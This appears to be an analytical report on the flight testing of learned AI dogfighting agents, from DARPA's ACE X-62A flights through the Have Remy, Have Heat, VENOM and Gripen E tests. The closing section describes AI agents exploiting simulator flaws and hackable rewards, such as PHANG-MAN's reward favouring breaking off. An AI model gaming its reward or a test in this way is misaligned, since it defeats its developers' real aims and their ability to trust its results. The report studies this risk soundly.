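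In February 2021, Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the AlphaDogfight simulator, hosted a practice event with more complex simulated fights, in which two friendly F-16s fought one enemy using missiles as well as guns. It was also adding safety considerations to the simulator. The plan was to hold dogfights between small aircraft later that year, then have AI fly an L-39 jet trainer against real opponents in late 2023 and 2024. Calspan, a flight-test company, was building a performance model of the L-39, and the laboratory was already testing the algorithms on its own small aircraft.

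Small drones are cheap to crash and expose software to real wind and delays, but they don't fly like fighters. Search thinks the differences in speed and manoeuvrability would probably invalidate any conclusions about high-performance aircraft drawn from drone simulations, and the same objection applies to some extent to drones in flight. DARPA eventually skipped the drone phase and went straight to the X-62A. Ryan Hefron, who succeeded Javorsek, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more. Skipping the drones was reasonable because the X-62A already had protections that made an agent's mistakes survivable.

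### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE was meant to increase pilots' trust in autonomy, so researchers needed a way to measure that trust. The University of Iowa fitted two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses during combat manoeuvres. The early flights did not need a working agent because, according to Johns Hopkins APL, another pilot acted as the AI and flew the aircraft while a test pilot sat in the back seat.

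Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots carried out a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that was controlling their aircraft in a dogfight. The agent was presumably played by a pilot, as in the flights that the laboratory described. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and task performance. They proposed judging trust by how pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working. They compared these measures with conventional trust ratings but did not establish whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

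SoarTech, which had finished fifth in the AlphaDogfight Trials, led the first phase of work on a model of pilots' trust for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. An eye tracker would record the same thing whether a pilot who hardly looked up from another task was relying on a good agent or failing to notice a bad one. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the next step was to compare pilots' trust with what the dogfighting software could do.

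Smith and Schnell's later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), compared live manoeuvres with and without a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other work. With the system, pilots' trust and task performance rose and their workload fell. But the agents' control was again only simulated, and more trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy, which can only be tested with a real agent that has real faults. According to DARPA, the Test Pilot School hosted a trust event in simulators in January 2023, with follow-up flights in the X-62A planned for later that year.

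### How the X-62A imitates other aircraft

The X-62A was useful because the Air Force had let untested controllers fly it for decades. The Test Pilot School had used the two-seat F-16 for more than twenty years to show students how other aircraft handle. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, says in Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista* that almost a thousand students and staff have used it to practise testing aircraft "with dangerously poor flying qualities".

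An aircraft of this kind imitates another by using a computer between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. The computer calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond to a command, then moves the real surfaces to produce that motion. If the imitated aircraft rolls at 90 degrees per second with the stick fully over, the computer makes the jet roll at the same rate, even if the jet could roll much faster. The computer can't reproduce motion beyond the jet's own limits.

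Before the ACE flights, the Air Force upgraded three parts of this arrangement. Calspan supplied a new simulation system, which makes the jet handle like another aircraft. Lockheed Martin supplied a model-following algorithm that extends the range of aircraft the jet can copy and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which lets outside software fly the jet. Calspan notes that its software runs alongside the original flight control computer.

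In the December 2022 tests, the X-62A was set to imitate an F-16, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers could choose which computer model of an F-16 the jet followed. If they chose the one in which the agents had trained, the aircraft would have behaved more like the simulator, closing part of the sim-to-real gap and making the transition easier than on an ordinary F-16. The laboratory does not say which model the team used.

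### From the agent's command to the control surfaces

SACS gives the agent the aircraft's state and converts the agent's commands into a form the lower layers can use. The ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as in the trials. They did not move the control surfaces directly, and Search describes direct control as unlikely to succeed. The F-16's designers traded some natural stability for manoeuvrability, so its flight control system has to keep correcting the aircraft. A human pilot's stick movements also go to that system, which determines how the control surfaces move.

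The 2024 flights show the conversion in more detail. The add-on requested a load and a roll rate. SACS turned the load into a pitch rate, while the roll rate went straight down to the lower layers, which worked out how far to move each surface. For an aircraft flying level with its wings level, the simplified model relates the two like this:

pitch rate = g(N − 1)/V

V is the speed. A 4 g request means pitching up at about 8 degrees per second when the aircraft is flying at 700 feet per second, and about 11 degrees per second at 500. An error in this conversion would affect every pull the agent made, and the agent could detect it only through the aircraft's response.

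### Safety trips and safety pilots

A separate system dating from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits while experimental software flies the jet, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the jet and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The safety pilots can also disconnect the agent at any time.

Gray, one of these pilots, says that a trip can be disconcerting because the situation still seems to get worse for a moment before it improves. He describes the agents as "completely unproven robots", yet the school classed all of these test flights as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The 2022 upgrade did not change the trips.

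That judgement doesn't depend on understanding the neural network. The trips respond to what the aircraft is doing, so they work in the same way for a good agent, a bad one or a student pilot. This allowed engineers to load a new network without first proving that it was safe in every situation. (Using such a system as a general answer to simulator exploitation, or as grounds for certifying a learned controller, is a harder matter.)

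A trip does not measure whether a tactic is any good, because an agent could stay within all 200 limits while relying on a gun that works only in software.

### Rules that made the old head-on attack worthless

The agents also had to obey limits that were absent from the AlphaDogfight simulator or set much lower there. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, a contractor whose agents flew in ACE, lists two conditions for calling off a practice fight: going below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The trials had a hard deck of 1,000 feet and no separation rule. The higher floor gives a safety pilot time to act, since a jet descending at 600 feet per second takes more than ten seconds to hit the ground from 10,000 feet, compared with less than two from 1,000 feet.

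The separation rule matters more for tactics. In the head-on pass from the trials, the aircraft close at 1,250 feet per second. If the opponent flies straight, an agent turning away at 9 g needs about 2.6 seconds to open a gap of 1,000 feet, so it has to start turning when the opponent is still 3,300 feet away. The simulated gun did no damage beyond 3,000 feet. If both aircraft turned away in opposite directions, they could wait until about 2,300 feet, but by then a perfect attacker would have done only 7 percent of the damage needed for a kill. An agent transferred unchanged from the trials would therefore have had to give up its best attack or repeatedly break the rule.

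Developers can teach such a rule through the reward, and PHANG-MAN's hard-deck penalty shows how. At each step, the agent lost:

4/(1 + e^((h − 1300)/20))

h is the height in feet. The penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200, so the agent starts losing points well before it reaches the deck at 1,000. Two of the three policies could earn at most 3 points per step for a hit, so for them the penalty just above the deck outweighed the reward for a shot.

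The 13 versions of PHANG-MAN dropped below the hard deck, the minimum allowed altitude, in 30 of their 3,900 test fights, or about one in 130. In a simulator, a violation only loses the fight, but no test pilot would accept those odds on a limit that keeps a real aircraft from hitting the ground. A reward penalty can make violations rare, but something outside the network has to catch the rest. Breaking Defense reported that the ACE team worked on encoding safety algorithms for the AI pilot.

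According to Shield AI, pilots on early test flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Shield AI's engineers built the rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

It does not give the formula, but a simple version would allow a closing speed of up to d/10 feet per second at a distance of d feet. The agent could then close at 300 feet per second from 3,000 feet away but at only 100 from 1,000, and it would need 11 seconds to get from the first distance to the second. If the limit applied at every angle, it would rule out head-on gun attacks. The pilots may have been thinking only of attacks from behind, where closing too fast makes the attacker overshoot.

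This is the clearest published case of an ACE agent carrying over from simulation a habit that pilots didn't want in flight. It resembles the complaint about Falco, which received no penalty for getting too close. It doesn't prove that the agent exploited the simulator, because a badly chosen reward can cause an over-aggressive approach as easily as a simulator error can.

### Training in many slightly different simulators

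Pope and colleagues had named domain randomisation as one of the next steps for PHANG-MAN. In this method, the agent trains in thousands of variations of the simulator, each with slightly different settings for drag, engine response, sensor error and the like. It still learns to maximise its expected discounted reward, but the expectation is now taken over the simulator's settings as well as chance events within a fight. Developers hope that the real aircraft falls within the range of variations they covered.

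Randomising the simulator's settings during training discourages agents from exploiting some of its flaws. Suppose a trick works only if the engine responds within 0.2 seconds. If the response time varies evenly between 0.1 and 1 second during training, the trick works in about one fight in nine, so the agent gets little reward for learning it. However, an agent trained to handle the whole range may not get the best out of the engine it has. Randomisation also helps only with settings that someone thought to vary. If every version of the simulator leaves out collisions, varying the engine won't discourage head-on passes.

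Lockheed Martin tried the method on the X-62A in 2025 in Have Remy, a project with the Test Pilot School in which agents learned to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that the company developed dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved up through medium- and high-fidelity simulators, and at least five reached the aircraft, where participants judged that the transfer had worked. Simplified simulators run quickly, so the agents could practise in far more variations than one detailed simulator would have allowed. The detailed simulator then served as a check. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, hoped that the real world would be "some intersection" of the variations.

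Lockheed Martin had built SACS and come second in the trials, but this was the first time one of its AI systems had directly controlled the X-62A.

### Checks before flight

An ACE agent had to pass ground tests before it flew. According to Shield AI, engineers first tested an agent in a detailed simulator, then connected it to real aircraft hardware while the flight remained simulated, and only then flew it under supervision. The second stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, is well suited to catching a problem like PHANG-MAN's because the network runs on the equipment it will use in flight.

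The company expected an agent to destroy its opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it began with an advantage, and to be destroyed in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. It also measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed.

The first two of these demanding standards measure winning, so an agent that wins by exploiting the simulator would pass them easily and might score better than one that doesn't exploit it. If the over-aggressive agent went through the same process, it had met the company's standards before pilots objected to how it flew. The smoothness and g measures are more useful because they can flag flying that no real jet or crew should be put through, even when the agent wins.

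### Twelve flights in December 2022

Learned agents first flew the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 1 and 16 December 2022. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied the dogfighting agents. EpiSci (under its full name, EpiSys Science) and PhysicsAI had competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests, but not all of them were for ACE. The laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, used the same aircraft over the same two weeks to test agents that fought a simulated opponent from beyond visual range. The published accounts don't give the number of flights for each programme.

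The 17 hours reported for the tests were probably the total flight time, which over 12 flights comes to about 85 minutes each, an ordinary length for a fighter sortie. Lockheed Martin instead wrote of a "17-plus hour flight by an AI agent", while Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, wrote that the tests took place over a 17-hour period. A single 17-hour flight in a crewed F-16 is very unlikely, and DARPA says that its flights took several days, which rules out a 17-hour test period.

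On each flight, the team ran many tests with different starting positions, opponents and simulated weapons. The agents had to manoeuvre while staying inside the boundaries of real airspace. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. DARPA has not said what the differences were, so they could have been as small as the fraction of a g that Singletary and colleagues later measured, or large enough to change who won.

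The flights used a real jet but simulated opponents and weapons. They therefore tested whether the agents could handle real flight dynamics, delays and onboard computing. They could not test whether the agents relied on an unrealistic gun or the absence of collisions, because the gun was still unrealistic and collisions still could not happen. They also did not test a data link to another aircraft, since a computer supplied the opponent's position. The important step for addressing those risks was adding a second jet, which the team did in 2023.

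### Flying, fixing and flying again

During the December flights, engineers switched the software on the X-62A in minutes, so the two programmes could sometimes fly within hours of each other. An official on the Air Force's own programme told the Air Force Research Laboratory that engineers could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

Engineers used the data to update the models of the aircraft as well as the agents, because an agent retrained in a faulty simulator will tend to relearn the same habit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that engineers in Have Remy recreated the agent's in-flight behaviour in simulation, then developed and tested a fix within hours. If the simulator reproduces the odd behaviour, engineers can look for its cause on the ground, but if it doesn't, the simulator is probably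 missing something.

The ACE team sometimes revised flight control software within a day, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This figure reflects how much engineering the flights required, but it is a poor measure of how much the agents' tactics changed, because retraining can change all of a policy's learned numbers without altering a line of code.

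An agent updated within hours was also probably not retrained from scratch. One of PHANG-MAN's flying policies took up to a month to train. Computing had improved since then, and Shield AI says its agents complete millions of simulated dogfights per day. At one minute per fight, a million fights is nearly two years of flying. But adjusting an existing agent, or the code around it, would still be quicker than starting again.

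Retraining an agent to approach more gently can make it worse at something else, so all the ground checks have to be repeated. Correcting an agent after every flight also fits it more and more closely to one aircraft, one test range and the preferences of a few test pilots.

The rapid changes also took place inside a much slower programme. According to Search, preparing for a flight involved dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning, and ACE training could take years. But a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that joined in 2022 had a new type of network flying within six months. Every team worked with the same fixed observations, controls and task, and according to Search, teams often had to give up exploring other algorithms to stay on schedule.

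## What have the flight tests shown?

In December 2022, learned agents flew the X-62A against simulated opponents. In September 2023, the ACE team replaced the simulated opponents with a human pilot in a second F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), this was the first time an AI had flown an F-16 against a human-piloted one within visual range. DARPA announced the fights in April 2024 with a video and a press briefing, but released few figures.

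### From defensive starts to head-on passes

The team flew the dogfights over a couple of weeks and made them riskier in stages. In DARPA's video, Maryann Karlen, then deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, said they started with defensive set-ups, then moved to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose engagements. In the nose-to-nose engagements, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That must be the closing speed, because F-16s don't dogfight that fast, so each jet was probably flying at about 600 miles per hour.

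In this order, the setups where a mistake is most dangerous come last. When the agent starts on the defensive, the human is behind it and controls the distance. When it starts on the offensive, the agent chases its target and could run into it. In a head-on pass, both pilots have to keep clear, and closing at 1,760 feet per second, they would cover the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

The passes resembled the opening of Falco's fights, but if the jets came no closer than 2,000 feet, they could not have made its gun attack. To stay that far apart, even with both jets turning away at 9 g, they would have had to start turning when they were about 4,600 feet apart, well beyond the simulated gun's range. The flights therefore don't show whether Falco's head-on attack would work in the air.

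### The safety record

Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports DARPA's claims that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight and that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. In 2020, Falco had sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. The improvement is large, but the ACE team had written safety rules into the agents' software and backed them with fail-safes, so the flights don't show how the neural networks would have flown alone.

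The record is also short. The dogfights came at the end of a series of 21 test flights that began in December 2022. Even if all 21 had been dogfights against a crewed jet, an agent that broke a safety norm on 13 percent of its flights would have a 5 percent chance of completing them without a violation. Each flight probably included several fights, which would make the evidence stronger, but DARPA has not published how many there were. DARPA's two claims also don't cover the X-62A's automatic safety trips, which can disconnect an agent before a pilot turns it off.

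### Why nobody outside the programme knows who won

Officials refused to give the agents' win-loss record, citing "national security". James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said only that the agents "performed well in general". Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, argued that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing".

Hefron has a point, because a single score depends heavily on how the fights begin. For example, an agent might win 95 percent of the fights it starts behind its opponent, 50 percent of those it starts on even terms and 10 percent of those it starts on the defensive. With equal numbers of each, it would win 52 percent overall. If it started three-fifths of the fights behind its opponent and one-fifth in each of the other positions, it would win 69 percent without flying any better.

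However, this is a reason to publish separate results for each starting position rather than withhold them all. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the agents beat the pilots, or how much worse the agents did in the air than in simulation. The second comparison matters more for judging whether the agents exploited flaws in the simulator. An agent that won 90 percent of its head-on starts in simulation and 50 percent in the air would have done respectably against a trained pilot, but the drop would suggest that its tactics depended on the simulator. The ACE team may well have made this comparison in private.

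*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that the X-62A had flown about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. This is the one public hint about the score. It is plausible given the AlphaDogfight result, but "some versions" could mean the best of many, and the article gives no scores or starting positions. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* has since described AI systems as routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range.

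### The Air Force secretary's flight

Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A's front seat on 2 May 2024. The AI flew the jet at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed F-16. Copp reports that the manoeuvres reached 5 g and that the two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other. Afterwards Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

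The flight showed that the Air Force trusted the aircraft's safety arrangements enough to put its civilian head on board. It was a demonstration for one passenger, with a known opponent and no live weapons. The agent did not have to decide whether the other jet was hostile, whether civilians were nearby or whether a shot was lawful. Kendall's conclusion about weapons therefore went much further than the flight could support, even though ACE had set out to match people's trust in the software to what it could do.

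### Evading missiles that weren't there

Have Remy, the 2025 missile-evasion project, shows more clearly how agents behave in the air because the people on board described what happened. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights that autumn. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". According to Lockheed Martin, the students completed more than 100 test points, which works out to roughly 17 per flight.

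Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, right at the aircraft's limit, and stayed above a minimum speed without pilot intervention. Aerospace America says the crew took over once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded its safety parameters. The two accounts are compatible if no agent ever exceeded those parameters.

Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. But Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes did things that pilots would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. James Wang, the flight test engineer in the front seat, called one flight "extremely nauseating". He recalled that to turn left, the agent banked right and pushed, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The push lifted the crew out of their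 seats in negative g, and the jet then dived.

People tolerate much less negative g than positive g, so a pilot would avoid this turn unless it offered a real advantage. It may have offered one, or it may equally have been a habit that training didn't penalize, if the reward ignored the crew's comfort. The flight over California couldn't settle the question because the missile was still simulated. If the simulated missile was easier to evade than a real one during training, the same was true in the flight.

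The participants were judging whether the agents' behaviour carried over from simulation to the aircraft, not whether every agent survived. In some scenarios, no manoeuvre could have saved the jet. They concluded that the behaviour did carry over, which is good evidence that the simulator reproduced the jet's motion well, but is not evidence about the missile.

### How much the dogfighting agents knew

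A dogfighting agent on the X-62A received its opponent's state as data, as Search described. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the Air Force disclosed, some time after the mock dogfights became public, that the X-62A and the F-16 had been exchanging data the entire time.

A spokesman for the test wing at Edwards gave a different account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, saying that human operators locked onto the targets in the earlier tests while the AI flew the plane. Both accounts could be true if a person selected the target and the data link then supplied its position. The spokesman also dated those tests to 2024, so he may have meant flights after the ones in September 2023.

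In either case, the opponent helped the agent by sharing its position over a data link. The link works even when the other jet is behind the agent, below its nose or in front of the sun, where a radar or a pilot might lose track of it.

### Twenty-seven intercepts by infrared

The Air Force removed some of that help in April 2026, in a test called Have Heat. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the X-62A carried an infrared search and track pod, which finds aircraft by their heat. The pod sends out no signal, so it doesn't reveal the aircraft carrying it. It can also help find aircraft designed to hide from radar.

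According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the pod tracked a real T-38 jet trainer and sent the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into a "tactical intercept position". The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The wing spokesman said that this time the AI had locked onto the targets itself. In Lockheed Martin's description, the pod did the tracking, so the agent probably selected a track and flew towards it. It did not have to recognise an aircraft in a raw infrared image.

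An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but, unlike a radar, can't measure its distance directly. A fighter can estimate the distance by moving sideways and measuring how far the target's direction shifts. If the target is 60,000 feet away (about 10 nautical miles) and the fighter moves 1,000 feet to one side, the direction shifts by just under one degree. Measuring that shift wrong by a tenth of a degree makes the distance estimate wrong by about 10 percent. If the target moves 100 feet to the same side in the meantime, that adds an error of about the same size.

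Have Heat was a real departure from the AlphaDogfight simulator, which always gave Falco the exact distance. How much the two differed is unclear because neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has said how the system estimated distance, or whether the T-38 also transmitted its position for safety. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) contrasts the test with earlier ones that relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

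### How an intercept differs from a dogfight

In an intercept, a fighter flies to a position from which it can identify or attack another aircraft. A dogfight would often begin from that position. During the intercept, the target may be flying straight and unaware of the fighter, and an error of a few hundred feet in the fighter's position rarely matters. In a dogfight, the opponent turns as hard as it can and often leaves the sensor's field of view, and the fighter has to point its nose within a degree of the opponent before a gun like the one in the AlphaDogfight simulator does any damage.

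A simple rule can fly a basic intercept. If the target stays in the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two aircraft are going to meet. So the fighter only has to turn whenever that direction drifts:

turn rate = N × drift rate

Both rates are in degrees per second, and N is usually between 3 and 5. If the target drifts to the right at 1 degree per second and N is 3, the fighter turns right at 3 degrees per second until the drift stops. Guided missiles have used this rule for decades. The rule needs only the target's direction, which is what an infrared sensor measures best. To arrive behind the target instead of hitting it, the fighter needs more information, including an estimate of the target's distance and heading, but this is still much easier than a dogfight.

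The published accounts don't mention the T-38 trying to escape or give the number of attempts. If the agent made its 27 intercepts in 27 attempts, its true success rate was very probably above 89 percent, but if it needed 54 attempts, it succeeded half the time. Ron Fehlen, who runs the Lockheed Martin division responsible, said the AI could do this "reliably", but readers can't check that without the number of attempts.

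### Was the intercept agent learned?

Lockheed Martin's intercept agent probably used a learned policy. A program that follows written rules could also fly an intercept, so the best evidence is how the company made the agent. Lockheed Martin credits "Supermassive", a system for generating AI agents, and it used the Supermassive simulation engine to train the Have Remy agents on billions of simulated missions. It also says that Have Heat validated a full cycle from simulation through training to flight. But the company has not named the training method, and the agent could have combined a learned policy with ordinary guidance rules.

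This uncertainty limits what we can learn about Falco's descendants from Have Heat. If the agent was trained by reinforcement learning, the test is some evidence that the method can cope with a real sensor's errors. If the agent mostly followed rules, the test is mainly evidence that the pod, the computer and the flight controls can work together.

Alongside Have Heat, the school ran Have Holidays, which put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested rules meant to keep agents within limits set by the operators. The aircraft is now getting a radar and more computing power. The wing spokesman expected that work to finish by the end of 2026 and more elaborate tests to resume in early 2027. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), which relays a report from Defense Blog, says the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for X-62A tests in fiscal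 years 2027 and 2028 but had planned to pick three.

### AI control of ordinary F-16s

The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft. In a project called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model), the Air Force and DARPA have been fitting six other F-16s with equipment that lets an agent fly them. According to Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, the modified jets first flew in June 2026 and first flew under an agent's control in July. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agent.

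The equipment controls the jet's thrust, its control surfaces and some of its sensors. According to DARPA (2026), it doesn't change the aircraft's core software, and the pilot can move between human and AI control with a switch.

The VENOM flights could become a harder test of the sim-to-real gap than the X-62A flights were. Engineers could set the X-62A to imitate the simulated F-16, but a VENOM jet handles like a real one. With six VENOM jets, engineers can also check whether an agent works equally well in aircraft with different engines, wear and small faults, or has only adapted to one of them.

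So far, the announcements report only that an agent controlled the flight. They don't describe an opponent, a fight or a comparison with simulation. The practice fights have taken place in software. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* reports that simulations for VENOM began in 2024 with one-on-one combat and had moved on to two against two, within and beyond visual range.

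### Several aircraft, beyond visual range

VENOM will supply the aircraft for DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). DARPA's *AIR* describes the goal as AI tactics for several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, first on crewed F-16s and later on an uncrewed combat aircraft. Patrick Highland, who led the study of pilots' trust described earlier, now manages the programme. He told Shephard, in *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, that the plan is to move from one aircraft to several.

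The change in distance matters as much as the change in numbers. At 30 nautical miles, a missile averaging 3,000 feet per second needs about a minute to reach its target. Whether it hits depends on what each side's sensors picked up, what the target does during that minute and how the missile's guidance responds. In a test flight the missile is simulated, so the result depends on a computer model of the missile. A learned agent might therefore exploit a flaw in that model, and flying the fight in real jets would not expose the flaw.

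DARPA has made better simulation part of the programme. Shephard's *Lockheed Martin to work with DARPA on AI effort* describes a $4.6 million contract for Lockheed Martin to make the government's simulation models faster and closer to how real systems perform. In July 2026, Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running AIR, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war, and how far people can trust it in those conditions.

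The Air Force wants to use the results in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. TWZ reports that the service now hopes to field the first operational jets by 2030, two years later than the date it gave in 2024. The Air Force still expects people to authorise lethal attacks.

### Sweden's Gripen E flights

In June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing announced that Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, had controlled a Gripen E, a fighter already in production, on three flights in Sweden. The flights took place between 28 May and 3 June, ten months before Have Heat. Centaur flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, it used the Gripen E's own sensors against a real Gripen D, and the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles.

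Helsing trains Centaur in simulation by reinforcement learning, the same method used for the American agents. The task was different from the X-62A's in 2023. At long range, the agent has to bring the aircraft into a good position for a missile shot and then evade the opponent's return shot. It doesn't have to keep a gun within a degree of a turning target or avoid a collision moments later.

There is little reason to doubt that the flights happened as described, because the companies gave exact dates and named the aircraft, and the Swedish government's defence procurement agency had commissioned the work. The announcement is good evidence that a learned agent can fly a production fighter using live sensor data. But both companies sell the products they described, and they published no count of fights, shots or wins, so readers can tell very little about whether Centaur would beat a good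 pilot.

### A drone dogfight in China

China's best-known claim came earlier and involved much smaller aircraft. In March 2023, the South China Morning Post described a paper by Huang Juntao and colleagues at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, published in a Chinese aeronautics journal. The team had flown two small drones against each other, one controlled by an onboard AI and the other by a person on the ground. The newspaper reported that the AI gained the upper hand within about 90 seconds, and that the person tried to lure it into the ground by diving but failed.

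This was a real flight six months before the X-62A's dogfights, so DARPA's claim of a "first" is true for full-size fighters but not for aircraft in general. The flight also seems to conflict with Copp's report that there was no indication China had run such tests outside a simulator, though the American officials may have been thinking only of jets.

A journal paper lets other researchers examine the method, unlike DARPA's and Saab's announcements. But the Chinese fight is weaker evidence that AI beats human pilots than the AlphaDogfight match is. It was apparently a single fight, and the human flew from the ground, without a cockpit view or the feel of the aircraft, and with some delay on the controls. Search's objection that small drones fly too differently from fighters also applies.

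### The tests side by side

| Test | Information available to the agent | Opponent | Published result | Withheld or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese drone fight, reported March 2023 | Probably positions shared by radio | Small drone flown from the ground | AI ahead within about 90 seconds | Results of any other fights |
| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Opponent's position and motion, sent as data | Crewed F-16 | No breach of safety norms and no pilot takeover, according to DARPA | Wins and losses (withheld for "national security"), number of fights |
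| Kendall's flight, May 2024 | Probably the same | Crewed F-16 | Manoeuvres up to 5 g | Which agent flew, and how the fights ended |
| Gripen E, May–June 2025 | The fighter's own sensor data | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Agent manoeuvred and told the pilot when to fire | Number of fights, shots and wins |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Data on a simulated missile | Simulated missile | More than 100 test points; behaviour matched simulation | How often the agents escaped |
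| Have Heat, April 2026 | Infrared tracks from a pod; source of distance unknown | Crewed T-38 trainer | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Number of attempts, the T-38's manoeuvres, training method |
| VENOM, from July 2026 | Not published | None reported | Agent controlled an F-16 in flight | Any measure of how well it flew |

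## Which simulator-exploitation risks remain, and what can catch them?

The test flights up to 2026 showed that learned agents can fly real jets safely under supervision, but not whether their tactics would work outside the simulator, because every weapon and some of the opponents were still simulated. Six risks remain. Some have appeared in air combat agents, while the evidence for others comes mainly from Go programs, video games and simulated spacecraft.

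| Risk | Seen in air combat agents? | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped rewards that part from the real aim | Yes, in simulation | The reward rises but the win rate doesn't |
| Costs missing from the simulator | Yes, in simulation and probably in flight | A small penalty changes the agent's behaviour sharply |
| Errors in flight, sensor or missile models | Small flight errors, yes; an agent profiting from them, not so far | The same commands produce a different result in the air |
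| Opponents unlike those in training | Only hints; the best evidence is from Go | A weak opponent beats an agent that beats strong ones |
| Safety limits that the agent leans on | No; seen in simulated spacecraft | The agent does much worse with the safety system off |
| New faults from retraining | Yes, in simulation | A new version fails in fights that the old one won |

### When the reward and the score disagree

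Developers train an agent on a reward that stands in for what they want, such as victory. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward function hackable if optimising it can make the true result worse.

Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN seems to have had a reward of this kind. Pope and colleagues describe one of its policies, the conservative shooter, as earning the same reward for a hit at any distance. But their published formula multiplies every hit reward by a further factor, which below 1,950 feet is:

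1/(1 + e^((1000 − d)/50))

Here d is the distance in feet. The factor is almost 1 at 1,200 feet, 0.5 at 1,000 feet and 0.02 at 800 feet. The conservative shooter therefore earned its full 3 points only between about 1,200 and 2,700 feet. The factor also applied to the policy selector's reward.

| Distance (feet) | Simulator's damage per second | Selector's points for a hit | Selector's points for being hit |
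|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.09 | −5.0 |

In an even head-on pass, PHANG-MAN's reward for hitting and its penalty for being hit cancelled out at 1,500 feet. At 800 feet, it lost almost 5 points for every step it stayed in the exchange, although it was doing more damage than at 1,500 feet. This reward favoured turning away, and in the final PHANG-MAN did tend to break off inside 800 feet. Pope and colleagues suspect that the tenfold health used in training caused this. The reward formula may be another cause, perhaps a stronger one, but they report no test that would separate the two.

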